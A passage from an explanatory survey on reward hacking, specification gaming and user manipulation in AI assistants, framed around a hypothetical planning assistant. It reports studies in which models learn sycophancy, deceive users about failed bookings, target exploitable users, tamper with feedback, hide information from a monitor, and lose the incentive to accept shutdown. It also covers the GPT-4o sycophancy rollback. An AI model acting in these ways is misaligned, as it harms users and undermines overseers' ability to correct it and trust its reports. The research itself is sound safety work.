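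MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose that 2% of ordinary messages are discouraging, and that five discouraging messages in a row would make Marta give up on her plans. Choosing each day's message independently from the top 10% could make a discouraging message ten times as likely, and five in a row 100,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent.

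*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when a quantilizer is the right choice. It splits true performance into the score and a hidden part that the score omits, and assumes that in ordinary behaviour the hidden part lowers true performance by at most $k$ on average. If the hidden part can only make things worse, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or plain imitation. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, a human planner sometimes tells a user to see a doctor about recurring headaches. This is occasionally the most valuable suggestion of the year, but a quantilizer would drop it because users rarely rate it highly.

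Carey's experiments used two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. The score for a hopping robot rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that score fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks, but better than imitation only with the hopping robot. In pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. An assistant that copies good human planners is therefore a serious alternative to a quantilizer.

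The case for sampling is stronger when the errors are few and large. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that can stay in any state, where a few states report a false reward. If 0.1% of states misreport their reward and rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that picks at random among the states with high reported rewards loses at most about 0.06 on average, while an agent that goes to the state with the highest reported reward could lose all of the reward.

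### Softer selection and capped rewards

A gentler change is to favour high-scoring suggestions without always sending the top one. In soft best-of-$n$, the assistant picks suggestion $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ all suggestions are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-$n$.

Khalaf and colleagues derive a rule for setting $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rises, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and score (expressed as a percentile) among the selected answers. The best setting is where that covariance falls to zero, so that a higher predicted rating no longer goes with a higher actual one among the suggestions Marta receives. In an artificial test, they made the score misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates,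 soft selection with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer. Finding that $\lambda$ requires a sample of true rewards, so the developers still have to collect real ratings, and the method can't correct for anything those ratings omit.

Results outside language models are more modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robot-control models, with 75 candidates per decision. The unsteered robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of this gain, and no single setting was best for both task success and safety under every kind of error.

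Another option is to lower the scores of unusual candidates. Yu and colleagues tested such a penalty on school mathematics problems where ordinary best-of-$n$ eventually lost accuracy as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving. However, the penalty may also make the assistant pass over a good idea because it is new.

Developers can also cap the reward during training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found in experiments that a lower cap reduced the learned score but improved the policy's win rate. A tenfold increase in the KL penalty had a similar effect. Rewards that rose quickly at first and then levelled off worked best. Marta's developers could give the maximum reward to any suggestion with a predicted rating of 8 or more, so that the assistant gains nothing by turning an 8 into a 9.5.

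In a discussion of Carey's post *When to use quantilization*, a reader compared a cap to paying teachers for getting pupils past a set mark. Good teachers would manage this without teaching to the test, but weak teachers would still have a reason to teach to it. Similarly, a cap leaves the assistant with a reason to send pep talks in any week that it can't otherwise bring up to an 8.

### Stopping before quality falls

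Early stopping ends training once an outside measure of quality starts to fall, and keeps the best version so far. *EvalStop*, which has a low rate of false alarms, stops training after two consecutive drops in the evaluation score. It caught 99.3% of runs in which the model was exploiting its reward. Stopping every run at a fixed point also caught these runs, but cut short 64.5% of healthy ones. When the rule required four drops, it hardly ever triggered.

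The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time with an evaluation after every 5% of training, but less than 1% with an evaluation after every 30%. All these results come from simulated training curves, and the researchers built the exploiting runs so that evaluation scores peaked and then fell, which is the pattern the rule detects.

There is less evidence from real training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trained Llama2-7B and stopped when a detector signalled that the model was exploiting its reward. GPT-4 judged the resulting model substantially better than one from ordinary training, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper explains that the penalty restricts the policy from the start, whereas early stopping leaves it free until the detector signals a problem.

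Early stopping fails if the outside measure misses the same problems as the reward, as new Sunday ratings would. Marta's developers could instead use missed deadlines to decide when to stop, but each time they use a measure to choose between versions, they also select for versions that happen to do well on it. They should therefore use regret after six weeks only as a final check.

### Several reward models instead of one

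If different reward models make different mistakes, a suggestion that fools one of them will not fool the average. The benefit depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent models that $J$ correlated ones are worth:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

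In a simple model where value and error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain from selection is real. Averaging nine independent preference models would raise that share to 90%, but if the nine are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, it would rise only to 69%.

Measurements on real reward models confirm that the benefit is modest. Afrin and Shihab found that four models were worth about 1.5. In another test, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and reward models chose among them. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. No more elaborate method of combining the five chose significantly better answers than a plain average. Only 3% of the language model's solutions were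 correct, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

Afrin and Shihab prove by substitution that disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates flattery by one point, their scores are identical to those that accurate models would give if flattery were worth one point more, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

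### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

All these methods limit how hard a system pursues a fixed score. In an assistance game, the system instead treats the person's preferences as unknown. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The person and the system share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the system has to learn it from the person's behaviour while it helps.

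Their follow-up, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), shows why such a machine might let people stop it. Suppose Marta's assistant is considering blocking out her Saturday for paperwork. Doing so is worth $U$ to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant can go ahead, drop the idea or ask her. If it asks, and she knows what she wants, she agrees when $U$ is positive and refuses when it is negative. Asking is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than the value of deciding without her.

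If the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $s$, the gain from asking is

$$s\,\varphi(\mu/s) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/s),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $\mu = 0.5$, going ahead without asking is worth 0.5. The last column shows how often Marta could give the wrong answer at random before asking stopped being worthwhile.

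| Standard deviation | Value of asking | Gain from asking | Wrong answers the gain can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.57 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.000000005 | Practically none |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the assistant puts the chance that Marta would object at about 1 in 3.5 million. If the penalty for interrupting her is even 0.05 points, it asks her in the first two rows and goes ahead without asking in the others. So as the uncertainty in its model of her shrinks, the assistant has less reason to consult her, and after a year of ratings it could stop consulting her altogether.

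### When the model becomes confident

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a system has learned all it expects to learn from people, uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them correct it. This is most dangerous when the system is confident and wrong. If blocking out Saturday is worth −1 to Marta, but the assistant estimates its value at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will never ask her the question that would reveal its mistake.

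As defenders of assistance games can point out, a system that has correctly learned what someone wants does no harm by acting on it, but it can learn this only if it considered the right possibilities from the start. Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a system can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers make an error in setting up the possible reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes the difficulty worse, because behaviour alone can't show whether Marta postpones out of preference or bias. An assistant whose developers assumed that she chooses rationally would become steadily more confident in the wrong answer.

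Another reply is that people change, so a good model should never become completely certain. Suppose the variance of the assistant's estimate grows by 0.04 for every week since it last asked. After 25 weeks, a standard deviation of 0.1 has grown to about 1, and the gain from asking has returned to 0.20. Growing uncertainty is a sensible addition to any model of a person, but the developers must choose the rate, and a rate that is too low brings the problem back.

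A more direct solution is to require consent for certain actions, whatever the result of the calculation. The assistant could be blocked from moving a deadline or cancelling an appointment until Marta confirms it. Such a rule is easy to enforce in ordinary software. With a very capable agent, the worry is that the rule gets in the way of the agent's objective and so gives it a reason to get around the rule. Confirming actions also takes Marta some time, and she may start to confirm everything without reading it.

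The developers can also treat making the decision herself as one of the things Marta values. She may want to choose how she spends Saturday even if the assistant would have chosen the same thing. A system that gives weight to this has a reason to ask her even when it can predict her answer with high confidence.

### Removing the reward for influence

An assistant that asks for feedback can still influence the feedback it gets. A pep talk may put Marta in such a good mood that she approves of whatever the assistant asks about. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The system takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it draws independently from the same policy.

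Suppose that half of the assistant's messages are pep talks, and that each one adds 2 points to whatever Marta judges next:

| Suggestion | Approval on its merits | Ordinary feedback | Average decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Plan with a pep talk | 6 | 8 | 7 |

With ordinary feedback, the pep talk scores higher because of the good mood it caused. With decoupled feedback, the good mood raises the scores of both suggestions by an average of 1 point, so the plain plan keeps its lead. In the researchers' simulated environments, agents trained with ordinary feedback learned to tamper with it, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

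The method takes Marta extra effort, because she has to judge suggestions she didn't receive. It also works only if the influence affects all suggestions equally. If pep talks make her fonder of pep talks in particular, they will still have an advantage.

Decoupling doesn't deal with strategies that take several weeks to pay off. For these, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of the total of all later rewards, the system learns to maximise only

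$$r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer understands and expects to work.

If an assistant trained this way lowered Marta's expectations, as in the earlier example, it would lose 2 points at first. It would get no credit for the later gains, because no reviewer would approve a discouraging message as useful for her. Reviewer approval also avoids the main weakness of a purely myopic objective, since a reviewer can reject clickbait for its later effects.

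Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings where an early action can corrupt a later reward. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so they were trivial to pass. With the new method, its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on thorough, held-out tests. The researchers repeated each kind of training ten times.

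The other settings were a loan task, where a model could secretly encode an applicant's nationality to get past a monitor, and a grid world, where an agent could block a camera to score twice. In each setting, ordinary training led to the exploit and the new method did not. When approval depended on actual outcomes, such exploits could return even though the system still optimised one step at a time. Marta's developers therefore couldn't use Sunday's rating as the approval for Wednesday's suggestion.

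The method doesn't help when a single action earns an undeserved reward, as with sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The system also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action being evaluated, and it can't learn excellent strategies that nobody would have predicted to work. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think the risks from incomprehensible strategies are still limited. Marta's assistant is a better candidate than most, since weekly planning doesn't need strategies beyond human understanding.

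### Limits on how far preferences may move

Developers can also limit preference change directly, whatever causes it. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 proposal by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- The system must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values.
- The person must still endorse the course of events at the end.
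- The system may shift the person's preferences only by a limited amount.
- It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve their options.

The limit on preference change is the most concrete. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ between a person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline, then

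$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

Kanwal and Tran describe $B$ as a budget for total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on its speed. Marta's developers could measure $\Delta_t$ each week as the gap between how the assistant's users and the calendar planner's users rate the same ten descriptions of weeks. With a budget of 4, a gap of 0.5 points for six weeks would be acceptable (a total of 3), but a gap of 0.4 points for twelve weeks would not (4.8). The rule is therefore stricter about small, lasting changes than about larger, temporary ones.

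The formula's second condition limits how far preferences have moved from the baseline, but not how fast they are moving. To limit speed, developers would need to cap the weekly change in $\Delta_t$. The formula also compares expected preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the assistant made half its users much stricter with themselves and the other half much more lenient, the average gap could be zero. The developers should compare the spread of ratings as well as the average.

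The constraints also depend on each other. A person whom the system has manipulated may well endorse the result, so requiring endorsement at the end protects people only in combination with the other constraints. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline, though they suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system. They report no experiments, but their proposal that requirements should grow with a system's influence is still useful, since it would put few demands on a calendar planner and many on a companion chatbot that people talk to every day.

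### Preserving a person's options

An assistant could also help Marta without a model of what she wants, by increasing her control over what happens. Researchers call this control empowerment, and usually define it as the mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world. If Marta's choice on Monday determines which of four equally likely weeks she will have, her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the assistant has already booked everything, so that every choice leads to the same week, her empowerment is 0 bits.

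Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed this into a training method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant learns to estimate how strongly a person's actions affect the future, and acts to increase that effect. They proved that under certain assumptions this also helps the person achieve a wide range of possible goals. The method outperformed an earlier empowerment method in tests with simulated people, both in a grid world with obstacles and in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*.

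Such an assistant has no predicted rating to maximise, so it gains nothing by flattering Marta or lowering her standards. But it can't tell options she cares about from options she doesn't. It might keep Saturday free for a hundred activities she would never choose, or put off a commitment she wants to make. It may also increase her options by reducing other people's, for example by leaving every school run to her partner. Empowerment is therefore more useful as a constraint, which is how Kanwal and Tran use it, than as the whole objective.

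### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The largest developers now also describe in writing what they want a model to value. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, which states that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it more than is good for them, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. By this standard, Marta can hand over her scheduling if she would still be happy with that after thinking about it.

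Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This resembles the test of whether Marta would accept a method if she knew how it worked. The constitution is also relevant to fully updated deference, because Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and doesn't want this priority to depend on how uncertain Claude is about its own judgement.

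In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest evidence of it. A year earlier, OpenAI had added guidance against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

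The companies have published only an outline of how they train models to follow these documents. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers and conversations where the constitution is relevant. OpenAI has trained reasoning models on the text of its safety rules, and says it is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

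A document setting out how a model should behave avoids some of the problems of ratings, because a company can use it to forbid even manipulation that users enjoy. But training still needs a signal, and when a model provides one by ranking answers on how well they follow the document, those rankings are another proxy that training can over-optimise. The documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but much weaker evidence of how their models behave.

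### Matching options to problems

No single option covers every problem, but several combine easily. For Marta's assistant, a reasonable start would be to choose time slots at random from the ten best of 500 drafts, require her consent before moving a deadline, and train on reviewers' approval instead of Sunday ratings.

| Problem | Option | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
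| A few suggestions have hugely inflated scores | Quantilizer | Gives up the very best suggestions | Harm that is common in ordinary behaviour, or builds up over many steps |
| The highest scores are unreliable | Soft selection or capped rewards | A sample of true ratings to set the strength | Anything the ratings omit |
| Quality falls late in training | Early stopping | Frequent outside evaluations | Blind spots shared by the reward and the evaluation |
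| One reward model has errors of its own | Ensemble | Training and running several models | Errors the models share |
| The system acts without asking | Assistance game, with required consent for important actions | Interruptions | Confident mistakes wherever consent isn't required |
| A message affects the feedback on itself | Decoupled approval | Extra questions for users | Influence that favours one kind of suggestion |
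| Influence pays off only after several steps | Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval | Good strategies that reviewers can't foresee | Sycophancy and other single-step exploits |
| Preferences drift for any reason | Limit on preference change | Regular measurement against a comparison group | Which changes are good for the person |
| The system doesn't know what the person wants | Empowerment as a constraint | Slower commitment | Which options matter, and effects on other people |

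## Testing before release whether training exploits people

The developers of Marta's assistant need to find out before release what training has taught it, whichever objective and limits they choose. In several experiments, researchers optimised a system against a model of people and then checked what it had learned to do. The results show what a release test has to detect and why the usual tests can miss it.

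### A system trained to steer simple choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built a system that steers people's choices in a game with two squares. On each turn, the player picks a square and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before the player picks, the system decides which of the squares would pay. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. One square is the target, and the system earns a reward of its own only when the player picks it.

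Training the system on people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers trained it on a model of them. They first fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without such an opponent, training it to predict a player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train the system to steer the network's choices. When 157 new people played against the system, the network estimated each person's next choice from their game so far.

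The network picked the target square 76.4% of the time, and the new people picked it 70% of the time. Without steering, the figure would be about 50%, so roughly three-quarters of the effect carried over to people, because the network had learned habits that many players share. The system mostly placed the target square's rewards where the player was likely to find them and the other square's where the player was unlikely to look. These tactics depended on how people in particular learn. Simulated players that used Q-learning picked the target only 55.2% of the time against the system trained for people.

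The effect may have been smaller in people because the new players came from a different pool of participants. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that such a system can push a game into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, where the network's predictions are less reliable. They also compared 162 versions of the system and kept the one that did best against the network, which favours versions that exploit the network's errors. But when they ran the whole procedure on simulated Q-learners, the gap almost disappeared (73.8% against the network and 73.4% against the learners themselves). So unusual situations and selection don't always cause a large gap.

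In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. A trained system raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 turns by reordering the symbols, without any information about how the individual player was responding. Withholding Marta's personal history from the assistant would therefore not rule out exploitation, because a system can also use weaknesses that most people share.

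The same method can also train a system to be fair. In a ten-round investment game, the player could send money to the system, the researchers tripled it, and the system decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. With real people, the selfish version earned more than either the fair version or random repayments, and the fair version left the smallest gap in earnings. When players invested little, both versions made large repayments in the early rounds to build trust, so a short test could have failed to tell them apart.

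### Auditing rewards from users' behaviour

People outside the company usually can't see the rule a system uses to give rewards. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose detecting harmful rules from records of users' behaviour. They fitted very small networks to people's choices in the two-square game and the key-pressing task. For each person, they then calculated the preference at which the network settles if one option keeps giving no reward.

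In the two-square game, steering moved this resting preference from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, equivalent to raising the chance of picking one of the squares from 44% to 75%. An auditor would flag users whose resting preference drifts outside the range found in ordinary play. A person's resting preference before steering also predicted how susceptible they were to it (correlation −0.60). Of the participants, 36% resisted.

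Marta's developers could apply the idea to records of which suggestions users accept, with the calendar planner's users as the reference group. A flag would show that something had changed a user's behaviour, but not what it was or whether the change was harmful. The developers should keep the susceptibility scores away from the assistant, as with data on how easily Marta gives in.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

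Dezfouli and colleagues told their system which choice to get people to make. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot learns to manipulate people when it is trained only to get good ratings.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The chatbot gave only one or two replies in each conversation. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

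| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | The user trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
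| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in three Gemma models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky activities always turned out well enough to improve later ratings.

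In real therapy-style conversations, many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in that setting with a mix of users. Some rewarded encouragement and were described in their background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others rewarded sound advice and were described as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while advising the rest appropriately.

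Removing the word "gullible" from the notes would not have stopped the chatbot from targeting exploitable users. In follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, the notes distinguished the two groups only by favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and it learned faster than it had from the original notes. When it started with the same information about both groups, it used the conversation to tell them apart and made more mistakes. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

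### When the system can't tell users apart

To target the users who will reward bad advice, a chatbot needs a cue that shows who they are. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues examined what a chatbot learns when it has almost no such cue. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations in which simulated users discussed a personal problem, with each user's emotional reaction as the reward. They varied, from none to half, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

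They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of these posters to be at fault. Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters at fault, meaning it took their side without naming anything they did wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. Training with validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share.

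The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might have become readier to endorse everyone. Zhang and colleagues separated the two explanations with signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of faultless posters whom the model endorses, $F$ is the share of posters at fault whom it endorses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

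Here $d'$ measures how well the model separates faultless posters from those at fault, and $c$ measures its bias against endorsing anyone. The original model endorsed 61% of faultless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives $d' = 0.69$ and $c = 0.07$. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered $c$ by 0.46 and slightly raised $d'$, so the model still separated the two groups but endorsed more people in both. With $d'$ held at 0.69, the same drop in the original model's $c$ would raise its endorsement rate from 61% to 77% for faultless posters and from 34% to 52% for those at fault.

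Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. The model's endorsement of posters at fault rose by 11 points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't ask. Marta could therefore receive more reassurance because other users want it, even if she has asked for frank advice.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model learned to treat users differently according to that goal. It endorsed at least 96% of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed the others less often than before. Developers may not know how much a model can infer about a user, so they have to test both for behaviour that targets certain users and for behaviour that affects all users alike.

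The controlled experiments covered only small models and one kind of conversation. Zhang and colleagues also took publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy and compared each one with the model it started from. Five of the six usable models had become more likely to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. These models differ from their starting points in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the mix of users caused the change.

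### Fixes and tests that gave false reassurance

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

Filtering worked better. Another language model removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy-style setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

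Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user in training was exploitable. When only 2% were, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the chatbot much safer in the therapy-style setting. Zhang and colleagues' models also hardly changed in their scores on sycophancy and empathy tests, partly because one test counted any warm reply as validating, even if it also said the person was at fault.

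The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who looked only for stated bad intentions would have found very few.

### How far to trust simulated users

Simulated users reward whatever they are instructed to reward, so a critic could say that these experiments show only that training finds high scores. Williams and colleagues accept that their ratings don't represent real users in general. They reply that training can lead to exploitation even if only a small minority of users are exploitable, as the 2% result shows, and that repeating the experiments on real people would be expensive and ethically difficult. The first point is a good reply to the claim that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, but nobody has measured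 how large the exploitable minority is.

*PRISM-X* (2026) provides some evidence from real people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which, and people preferred the two that had been further trained on PRISM ratings. These two were also more sycophantic than the others, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and tried harder to form a relationship with the user, by 0.63 points. Among answers of equal length, one extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 extra points on a 100-point rating.

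Real ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, and training on them can increase it. The change was far milder than in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but they collected new ratings in every round, while this training used a fixed set of old ones.

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users' overall ranking of the models was almost identical to the real one. But they picked the participant's favourite model only 32% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as real people did. In full conversations, they valued relationship-seeking less than real people did, so a simulated test could miss a system that gains high ratings by acting like a friend.

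Simulated users also differ from people in ways that could hide other problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too positive in their feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping assistants with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, and they exposed different failures from those real users encountered.

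Simulation can therefore help Marta's developers find out whether an objective rewards exploitation and what form it might take. They can't use it to work out how many of their users are exploitable, and some groups of users may still be at risk even if no exploitation appears in the simulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update with this kind of fault to ChatGPT, which 500 million people a week were using at the time. The company rolled out the new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

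OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

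Two changes to a reward can be harmless separately but favour flattery when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main reward and 6 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If thumbs-up has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the candid answer's total is $8 - 2w$ and the flattering answer's is $7 + 2w$. The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.25. If $w$ starts at 0, one change that adds 0.15 to it leaves the candid answer ahead, but two such changes put the flattering answer ahead.

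OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Results from its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, were generally good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so part of the evidence for releasing the model came from the same kind of signal that had helped to train it.

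Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, have volunteers try some models before launch and announce even small updates.

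The episode is the clearest case in which user ratings appear to have contributed to harmful behaviour in a widely used product. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test of the update without the thumbs-up signal.

Not all human ratings strongly favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the answer that agreed more with the user only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the one that agreed less. When the user made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in votes from an open website and −2.3 points in a dataset that researchers designed to capture diverse values. Developers should therefore measure this bias in their own ratings, with a separate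 measurement for cases where agreement would be wrong.

### Biases that come with good answers

Training can also amplify a habit that raters don't care about. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how this can happen in preference training. Raters usually compare answers written by the model being trained, and their choices don't record their reasons. If the model's better answers happen to share a bias, the data will make the bias look desirable.

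The researchers built a model that tended to mention "AI" in its good answers and omit it from its poor ones. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting training pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, compared with 0.1% where only the rejected answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance (36% against 1.3%). After preference training, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

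Best-of-$n$ selection has the same effect. If a share $p$ of answers is biased, and every biased answer is better than every unbiased one, the best of $n$ is biased with probability

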